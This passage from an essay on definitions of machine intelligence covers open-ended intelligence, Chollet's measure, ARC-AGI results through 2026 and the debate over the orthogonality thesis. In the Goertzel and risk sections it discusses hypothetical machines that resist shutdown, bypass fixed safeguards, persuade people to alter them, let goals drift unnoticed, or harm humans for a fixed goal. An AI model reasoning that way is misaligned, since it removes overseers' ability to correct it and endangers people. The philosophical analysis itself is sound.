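Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure open-ended intelligence. It would give low scores both to a population whose members ignore one another and to one whose members all do the same thing. A good orchestra falls between these extremes, because its players respond to one another without all playing the same notes.

Their formulas use *entropy*, H, which measures in bits how uncertain something's state is. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information*, MI, between two things is how many bits you learn about one by seeing the other:

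MI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

The first part of the measure is integration, I(P). It is the entropy of all the members of population P taken separately, minus the entropy of the whole population:

I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

The second part is operational complexity, OC(P). It involves splitting the population into a group of k members and everyone else, and finding the mutual information between the two sides. One averages this over all groups of size k, then adds up the averages for every k from 1 to half the population:

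OC(P) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ, P − Xₖ)⟩

The measure of open-ended intelligence is then some function F of these two numbers:

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

The simplest example is a pair of lamps, each on half the time. They may be independent, agree 90 per cent of the time, or always agree. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, both are on 45 per cent of the time, both are off 45 per cent, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5 per cent. The pair then has an entropy of 1.47 bits, so I is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53. There is only one way to split a pair, so OC is the mutual information between the lamps, which is also 0.53.

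| Lamps | Entropy of the pair | I | OC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree 90% of the time | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both numbers are highest when the lamps are identical, although Weinbaum and Veitas regard identical members as redundant. F could correct this, but they never specify it. If F multiplied I by OC, the scores would be 0, 0.28 and 1, and the identical lamps would score highest. If it gave higher scores to values near one half, the lamps that agree 90 per cent of the time would score highest. Until someone chooses F, the measure does not determine which pair is more intelligent.

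The formula for OC also contradicts the paper's main text by giving independent members zero operational complexity. The main text gives them the highest, because the population as a whole then has the most distinct states.

Adding a lamp doesn't solve the problem. Three lamps that always match have an I of 2 and an OC of 1. If the first two lamps are independent instead, and the third lights up only when they differ, the lamps have four possible combined states rather than two, but OC is still 1 and I falls to 1. Any F that increases with I is therefore higher for the matching lamps.

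None of these formulas refers to goals, so even a complete version would not show whether a system had formed any. Two lamps wired to one switch would score the same as two lamps that controlled each other. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that the measure cannot show whether influence runs in both directions, and that it does not account for what signals mean to the agents that exchange them. They call their formulas preliminary and are not sure that individuation can be measured in general.

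### Becoming intelligent and being intelligent

The main objection to open-ended intelligence is that it describes how intelligence arises, not how much of it a system has. If a robot developed over twenty years by the process Weinbaum and Veitas describe, and a factory then made an exact copy of it in an afternoon, only the original would have gone through that process. But the two robots could do the same things, so most people would call them equally intelligent.

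Weinbaum and Veitas answer that they are asking a "prior question". Legg and Hutter asked what it means to be intelligent, but something has to become intelligent before anyone can measure its intelligence. This describes their project fairly and is a good reason to study where agents and goals come from. But it doesn't make their theory a substitute for a measure of ability. They mostly don't present it as one, and they call open-ended intelligence complementary to the usual concept.

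They go further when they call goal-oriented intelligence "therefore limited" and their own kind truly general. To support that, they would have to show something that an agent with a given goal cannot do, other than form a different goal. Their paper reports no experiments and leaves a working simulation to future research. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, Veitas (2019) set out to design a computational model of the process.

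Their theory also allows for the pi machine. They say that a stable identity is a fluid identity that has almost stopped changing. A collection of programs might organise itself over many years, happen to settle on computing digits of pi, and never change its goal again. It would have become intelligent in their sense and still have one fixed goal.

### Goertzel's version

Weinbaum's work changed the mind of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) includes his account of the change. He came to think that achieving a goal is "not the crux of intelligence", because a self-organising system may pursue one goal for a while before another replaces it. This fitted his own experience of setting goals and then redefining or abandoning them. He still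 intends Hyperon, the AI system he is helping to build, to achieve complex goals.

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel describes open-ended intelligence as the ability to combine individuation with self-transcendence. Individuation here means keeping oneself going as a distinct individual, and self-transcendence means growing into something that one's earlier self could not have understood. The two are in tension because a system that changes enough may no longer be the same individual.

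Goertzel uses this to argue that a paperclip maximiser would not be a general intelligence. Covering the universe with paperclips would destroy the machine's own individuality, so no open-ended intelligence would try to do it. He accepts that such a machine may be possible, but says it would be better to think of it as a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb. Even if this is more than a choice of words, the argument has a gap. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to turn itself into paperclips only after it had used up everything else, and it might maintain itself very well until then.

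The pi machine would never need to destroy itself, because the digits of pi never run out. It might also replace all its hardware and develop mathematics that its first version could not have followed. This seems very close to self-transcendence, except that its goal stays the same. If the machine still isn't an open-ended intelligence, the reason must be that self-transcendence requires changing one's final goal, and Goertzel's argument about self-destruction doesn't establish that requirement.

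Goertzel's open-ended intelligences may have a fixed final goal. He calls the pursuit of individuation and self-transcendence the "core goal" of every open-ended intelligence, and says their other goals tend to be subgoals of one or the other. If so, a system that gives up chess for poetry has changed only its subgoals. Goertzel might reply that this core goal is too paradoxical to work like an ordinary one, since a system pursuing it must both stay itself and become something else. But then it is hard to say what would count as achieving it.

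He also admits that people generally could not predict such a system's goals after it had transformed itself, although they might recognise them in hindsight. Weinbaum and Veitas likewise say that open-ended intelligence is unpredictable and therefore hard to put to a useful purpose. This matters for the risk argument because a machine with unpredictable goals might acquire harmful ones.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for ways to limit such changes. He doubts that making part of the software unchangeable would work, since an advanced system could bypass it or persuade someone to alter it. He would rather give the system *metagoals*, goals about how its other goals should change.

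One kind of metagoal is meant to make goals stable, and it relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a machine divides its effort between helping people and doing research, and each time it revises its goals, it moves halfway towards spending 60 per cent on helping people. If it starts at 100 per cent, it goes to 80, 70, 65 and so on, and if it starts at 20, it goes to 40, 50, 55 and so on. Each revision halves the distance between any two points, so the machine ends up close to 60 wherever it began. The theorem guarantees one stable point whenever each revision shrinks such distances by at least some fixed proportion, but it doesn't guarantee that the stable point is a good one.

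The other kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing but limits the pace. That would give people more warning, although small changes can still accumulate. If a machine's goals were 60 per cent devoted to helping people and that share fell by one percentage point a year, no single year's change would look alarming, but after sixty years the share would be zero. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and says that the problem cannot be fully solved in any general and realistic way.

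### Two later definitions based on self-maintenance

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from a similar idea, that living things have to keep themselves in existence. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues define intelligence as "the capacity of systems to generate evidence for their own existence", which they call *self-evidencing*. In their theory, a system that persists has a model of what causes the signals it receives, and it keeps the two in agreement by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world.

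A lizard's model might assign a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so being cold has a surprise of 3.3 bits and being warm has a surprise of 0.15 bits. The lizard can make its observations fit its model by moving into the sun. Its prediction of warmth therefore acts as a preference for warmth. Friston and colleagues also derive curiosity from this approach, because exploring now can help a system avoid surprises later.

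Self-evidencing doesn't require an agent to form its own goals. The agent's preferences are part of its model, and evolution or an engineer could have put them there. An engineer could build a pi machine whose model predicts that it will keep seeing new digits, and the machine would act to make that prediction come true. The theory is also very broad. Friston and colleagues say that their approach applies to everything "from rocks to rockstars", so it is easy for a system to fit it.

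Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, connects intelligence with the origin of life. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he sees intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. In one of his experiments, random bytes interacted as programs in a language with eight basic instructions. After a few million interactions, self-copying programs appeared and became more complex. Nobody had given them the goal of reproducing. They may have had no goals at all, but if they did, those goals formed in the same sense as in the island village.

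His book gives a similar account of living things. According to Lessonist's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a blog summary of the book, evolution gives bacteria better and better models of the world. Once a bacterium's model includes the bacterium itself and guides its behaviour, the bacterium has the goal of staying alive. Evolution produced that goal, and each bacterium inherits it.

Agüera y Arcas (2025) doesn't seem to require even self-maintenance of every intelligent system. In *What is Intelligence?*, he says that training a very good next-word predictor seemingly produced "a real AI" in 2021, when Google had its language model LaMDA. LaMDA did not have to keep itself alive, and its developers chose what it was trained to do. The pi machine would easily meet his definition, since it can predict what landowners will accept for their sites and then get them to sell.

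## 2019: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Agüera y Arcas judges a system by what it can predict and bring about. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that we also need to know how a system acquired its abilities. He regards skill as a product of intelligence, and intelligence as the ability to learn new skills from little knowledge and practice.

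He finds both ideas in Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Achieving a goal takes skill, but an agent that doesn't know which environments it will meet must also be able to learn new skills. AI researchers had mostly measured skill. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, described its aim as getting machines to perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Engineers have since built many machines that can perform one such task and nothing else.

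### How developers can buy skill

We can safely infer that a person who plays chess brilliantly is intelligent, because she had to learn the game, and whatever let her learn it would also let her learn many other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines. IBM's engineers worked out how Deep Blue should play, and neither the program nor what they learned from building it was much use outside similar board games. He thinks such a program records the results of its engineers' intelligence but has none of its own.

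Developers can also use data to give a program skill. Suppose a developer records the best way to steer in a hundred million positions of a racing game. In any new position, her program finds the most similar one on record and copies the steering. It drives very well, but it would be helpless in a game about chess or farming. Another hundred million positions would improve its driving but not its ability to learn. Chollet says that a system this simple could master any task for which someone can generate unlimited training data, including any video game.

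One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat some of the best players in the world. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet would reject Legg and Hutter's view that a large enough look-up table could be intelligent, because its builders would have had to put in every answer beforehand. He seems right that a high score doesn't show how well a system learns, since the same score can come from quick learning or from a great deal of help. But skill that builders put in is still skill, and a look-up table that traded shares better than anyone else would make its owner as rich as a system that had learned to trade equally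 well.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to the knowledge and experience it uses. He separates the learner from the *skill program* it produces for each task, which is a frozen set of instructions for doing that task. An evaluator then tests the program in situations that may differ from those in training. If a cook works out how to make omelettes, she is the learner and her recipe is the skill program, which someone else can follow without being able to invent a recipe.

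In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a chosen set of tasks, its *scope*, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill the evaluator considers sufficient for the task, and ω is the value she places on reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, everything that happens between the learner and the task during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that lead to sufficient skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

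The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. If S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, H(S) is its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X.

*Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the learner has at the start:

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S)

*Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the share that would still be missing if one had both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training:

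GD = H(S | start, training solution) / H(S)

*Experience*, E, adds up the useful new information that each step of training offers the learner in its current state:

E = Σ [H(S | state) − H(S | state, data)] / H(S)

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both points is to call every number above zero true, but this rule fails on a new point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would classify −0.1 correctly, because it is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

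This complicates Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because the simplest rule that fits the past may leave out something that later proves useful. In Chollet's example, a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest rule for getting as many sweets as possible so far would not be well educated.

To apply the formula to a single task, suppose two apprentices learn to repair coffee machines. Both are certain to become good enough, and the value and skill terms multiply to 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and each apprentice starts with priors of 0.2. One remembers everything her teacher tells her and needs experience of 0.4. The other remembers nothing until the seventh time he is told. The formula counts the same information each time because he hasn't yet absorbed it, so his experience is 7 × 0.4, or 2.8. A third worker is a robot built with the complete solution in its memory.

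| Worker | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast apprentice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Slow apprentice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

All three can repair the machines, and a customer might well prefer the robot, but it scores zero because it had nothing left to learn. Scores can exceed 1.0. An apprentice who needed experience of only 0.1 would score 2.0.

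As with Legg and Hutter's measure, no one can calculate these scores exactly, but Chollet hoped researchers would build computable approximations. He wanted a definition that would be useful in research, and he did not claim to have found the "one true" definition.

The formula also counts information but not computing time. A learner that thought about three examples for a century would score no lower for taking so long. Wang, by contrast, considers limited time and memory essential to intelligence. Chollet mentions that one might also want a learner to limit its computation, time, energy and risk, but leaves these out of the main definition.

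### Where the goals come from

The evaluator chooses the tasks, the scoring, the level of skill that counts as sufficient and the value of reaching it. Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale, and proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

Chollet's reason is that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of towns. If they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than someone who always goes to the farthest remaining town. He compares this to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but does not let them live on the surface of Venus.

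Choosing a scope also makes explicit the choice between goals, which in Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the reference machine. An evaluator using Chollet's formula has to state which tasks she values and how much. Two evaluators with different values could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and the formula would not determine which was right.

Chollet assumes that the learner's goal is to produce skilful programs, and says he does "not attempt to model why". His definition therefore doesn't require a system to form or revise its own goals. A system with one fixed final goal can score very highly if it learns fast.

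The pi machine taught itself engineering, finance and psychology to compute more digits. If it needed only a few weeks' practice at each, it would score well on all of them, whatever its reason for learning them. It might refuse to learn juggling, which produces no digits, and would then score zero on it. An evaluator could persuade it to learn by offering it a new computer in return. An agent that was always revising its final goal could do worse than the pi machine, because it might lose interest in each task halfway through.

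Choosing good goals could perhaps count as one more skill to learn, but the evaluator would then have to supply a scoring function for choices of goal, and the learner would be trying to do well by the evaluator's standard. Chollet's definition can measure how quickly someone learns what other people consider worth pursuing, but not whether she comes to want something nobody had in mind.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

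Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, then an input grid without its partner. The test-taker has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then draw the missing grid exactly, within three tries. One task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to move a red object until it touches a blue one.

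Every task is different, and Chollet kept some of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. He tried to limit the prior knowledge the tasks require to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from birth or very soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act for a purpose, along with simple counting and geometry, but not the ability to read or to recognise a cat.

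ARC-AGI-1 already involves a little goal inference, because no one tells the test-taker what the missing grid should look like. But she knows she has to draw a grid, and the examples show her what correct answers look like.

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that large language models' scores on the test took four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). Chollet and Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a foundation, to run the tests and award prizes for open solutions.

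ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but people take about 300 seconds to solve a typical task instead of 30, because several rules may apply at once. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

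Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of them, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC color codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

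### ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of short video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

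Each game has at least six levels. The first teaches the player how the game works and is easy enough that random key presses might occasionally complete it. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers ran a million random moves through each game to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. They also avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

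To make sure that two games were really different, the designers considered how long a program for playing them would have to be. If solving each game takes 1,000 lines, but one program of 1,000 lines can solve both, the games are probably too similar. Chollet's formula uses much the same comparison to estimate how much of a solution a learner already has.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four components of what it calls agentic intelligence: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It describes goal-setting as a "cornerstone of autonomy" and as the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". An agent is supposed to do this using its own "intrinsic drive" and clues in the game.

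The score depends on *action efficiency*, or how few moves a player needs in a game she has never seen. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. If the median is 40, an agent that completes the level in 80 moves loses credit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

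ARC Prize announced that humans score 100 per cent, but OpenAI later estimated from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The baseline for each level leaves out people who never finished that level, and someone who is quick at one game may get stuck in another.

The scoring counts only moves that affect the game, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs within a game, which is one part of Chollet's formula. It doesn't adjust for what a model already knew from its training. The new games and the restriction to core knowledge are meant to make this prior knowledge less useful, but they cannot remove it.

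### Results from March to December 2026

Frontier models scored 0.26 per cent when the test came out. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders blame the earlier, lower scores on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

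ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. This left the model with a list of recent moves and a few notes, but not the thinking behind them. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

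By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the *provider adapter* harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

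| System | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March | 0.26% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a machine that could solve the games would need to explore much more than people do. It now says that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

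The adapter seems the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. Chollet's formula also treats a learner's changing internal state as part of the learner. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness by December, with 81.2 per cent.

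People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of Astra's run would have covered over 1,400 human attempts.

Smaller systems also did well. One, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It tried a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then recorded which guesses it had confirmed or ruled out. Nobody had trained it on the test games. Zeng and colleagues had frontier models write each game's rules as a working program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan their moves. The models had to guess what counted as success in the same way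 they guessed everything else about a game.

### Inferring a goal and forming one

These results show that systems trained on objectives set by others can infer hidden goals as efficiently as humans, at least in small games. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that an agent can work out what to aim for without instructions even if it has no drives of its own, since a general aim of winning whatever game comes up is enough.

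But ARC Prize also says the games reward the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", which is more than the test can show. Suppose a level contains a red block, a blue block and a hollow square, and ends when the blue block is inside the square. Anna finds out which keys move the blue block, pushes it against the red one without result, then tries the square, which ends the level. Ben likes how the two blocks look side by side, and spends all his moves lining them up in a corner. Anna wins by inferring the level's goal, while Ben scores zero even though he may have formed a goal of his own.

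The designers fixed every win condition before anyone played, so each level has a correct goal. Finding that goal shows that an agent can infer goals, but an agent that pursues anything else fails the level, whether it was confused or had come to care about something else. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether Astra can form final goals. ARC Prize describes the games' goals as "closed-ended" and says it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

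A fixed final goal would not limit an agent here. If someone promised the pi machine a new computer for every level it completed, it would have as much reason as Anna to find out what the blue block was for. It would infer the designer's goal of completing the level and pursue it as an instrumental goal, not for its own sake.

ARC Prize is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only using known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe ARC-AGI-4's subject as open-ended innovation.

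Such a test could show that a model invents things, but it would still need a way to score the inventions. If judges reward surprising and useful inventions, a model can try to predict what they will find surprising and useful. It would then be inferring the judges' goal, as Anna inferred the designer's, although the task would be much harder and might have many good answers. The model could become a great inventor while inventing only to get a high score.

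Researchers looking for goal formation would probably have to stop scoring the agent. They could leave it in a world with no win condition and watch whether it kept returning to some activity, even after they gave that activity a drawback. If it kept lining up blocks after each move began to drain its battery, that would suggest it wanted something. The researchers would then have to check whether its training had rewarded neatness, and whether lining up blocks served some more general goal it already had, such as making the world easier to predict.

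Testing for goal revision would need a different experiment. Researchers could give an agent a final goal, let it learn a great deal about the world, and see whether it later gave up that goal without anyone rewarding or threatening it. They would also have to rule out that the agent had just found the task too difficult, because an ordinary benchmark would record a failure in either case.

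## 2021: does the risk argument use two meanings of intelligence?

No one can yet test whether a superintelligent machine would give up its final goal, so philosophers have done much of the arguing. In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the case for catastrophic risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". They reduce that case to two premises. The *singularity claim* is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. The *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both are true, a machine beyond our control could have a goal that leads to our extinction.

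Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who imagine a superintelligence escaping control picture something with all human mental abilities, only much better, which Müller and Cannon call *general intelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental intelligence*, which finds means to an end without judging the end. An argument that switches between meanings like this is invalid even if its premises are true.

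One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the thesis still applies to a generally intelligent machine. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would apply only to the machine's instrumental intelligence. The machine's planning could serve any goal, but its other abilities might lead it to reject some.

### Trying one meaning at a time

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then has to be true of agents that can think about their goals, as people do when two goals conflict or when they have moral doubts. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to question this and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that far outperformed people could not do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that such agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but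 would not, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon think human behaviour counts against all four claims, since people sometimes reflect, revise and act.

But the orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent *could* have almost any goal. Showing that such agents sometimes reject their goals would not refute it, since it would be true even if half of them did. One would have to show that they nearly always reject the harmful ones.

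The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence may be possible, but doubt that it would be dangerous. AlphaGo and its successors play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only moves on the board. To threaten humanity, a Go program would have to start considering power stations, bank accounts and people. Müller and Cannon call the set of things that an agent treats as relevant its *frame*, and they think that moving to a wider frame takes general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may move to a wider frame by realising that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and so let the child win.

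Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem is always roughly to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would have to resemble the general to threaten humanity. They ask why a machine that could rethink its problem this freely would never think about whether its goal was worth pursuing.

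The comparison does not support them as well as they suggest, because an agent can learn to consider everything that affects its goal without learning to question the goal. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she has widened her frame but kept her goal. She could also ask whether her side deserves to win, but she can command brilliantly without asking. Omohundro's chess robot likewise thinks about electricity only because it needs electricity to play chess.

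### The Go machine's thoughts

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved AlphaGo whose only goal is still to win at Go. They list four thoughts that believers in the risk argument expect it to have, including that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They then list ten that it apparently cannot have, including that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing someone should be avoided because it hurts them, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

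Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might justify the line. One is relativism about goals, the view that no goal is really better than any other. Reflection then cannot reveal a better goal, so even a general intelligence would have no reason to change its own. They object that people who warn of extinction would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with someone who disagreed.

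The other assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. It might realise that it ought to stop but carry on anyway, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while agreeing that he shouldn't. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, and Hume denied it. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would then be dangerous. But the risk argument doesn't need a machine that lacks all motivation. A bank robber may know that robbery is wrong, and he is dangerous because he is highly motivated to get the money.

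### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Even when his paperclip maximiser considers changing its goal, it does so to make more paperclips. He says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. Ethical reasoning can serve one too, since a machine that needed a philosopher's help might have to win an argument with her about ethics. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence could therefore be better than people in virtually every domain, as Bostrom's 2014 definition requires.

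Häggström also considers the four ways of saving the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, because people can. It would also act on any revised goal, because AI theorists use "goal" for whatever an agent acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal, and thinks this may depend on its design. His main defense of the thesis is that it would rarely revise that goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had. The exceptions would mainly involve threats and bargains.

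He thinks the two lists of thoughts mix two senses of "accessible". A thought is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider them all. But more intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible. A very intelligent machine would be less likely than a toddler to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

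One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing all humans wouldn't change how many games it wins, the killing has zero utility, and the machine is right to reject the thought. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily than the machine because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. His nearest human equivalent to the machine's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother.

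This answers the objection that the line is arbitrary, but only if "better" and "worse" refer to the machine's own goal. If some things are better regardless of what anyone wants, the machine could be mistaken to reject the thought.

### What moral realism would have to add

Häggström accepts that this leaves a gap. He first tries definitions of "bad" that do not depend on the machine's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments or reducing the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Commandments, but it could disregard this because its goal concerns Go.

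*Moral realism* is the view that there are objective moral truths. It would not be enough by itself to change the machine's mind. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn those truths, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. Häggström calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three. Applied to the Go machine, his view comes out roughly like this:

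| Thought | Could the machine consider it? | Would it accept it? | Would it act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stabbing people hurts them. | Yes | Yes | Only if that affected its games |
| Killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. | Yes | Yes | Only if that affected its games |
| Killing everyone would be objectively wrong. | Yes | Only if there are moral truths it can learn | Only if knowing them compels it to act |

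If the Tall Order is true, the paperclip maximiser will abandon its goal. Häggström had told Lindenfors that a machine that did this could never have been a true paperclip maximiser. He now admits that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumed that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

The essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends something close to the Tall Order. It argues that if moral realism is true, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were really rational, it would then pursue pleasure. This argument depends heavily on the meaning of "rational", and Bostrom deliberately defined intelligence so that an agent could plan superbly without being rational in that sense. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50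 per cent, which is still high enough to cause serious concern.

Even a machine that did what was objectively right might kill us. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters. If so, a machine that did what was right would try to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains produce it inefficiently. Bostrom suggests letting the machine convert almost everything but keeping the Milky Way for us, which would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Müller and Cannon agree that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse it.

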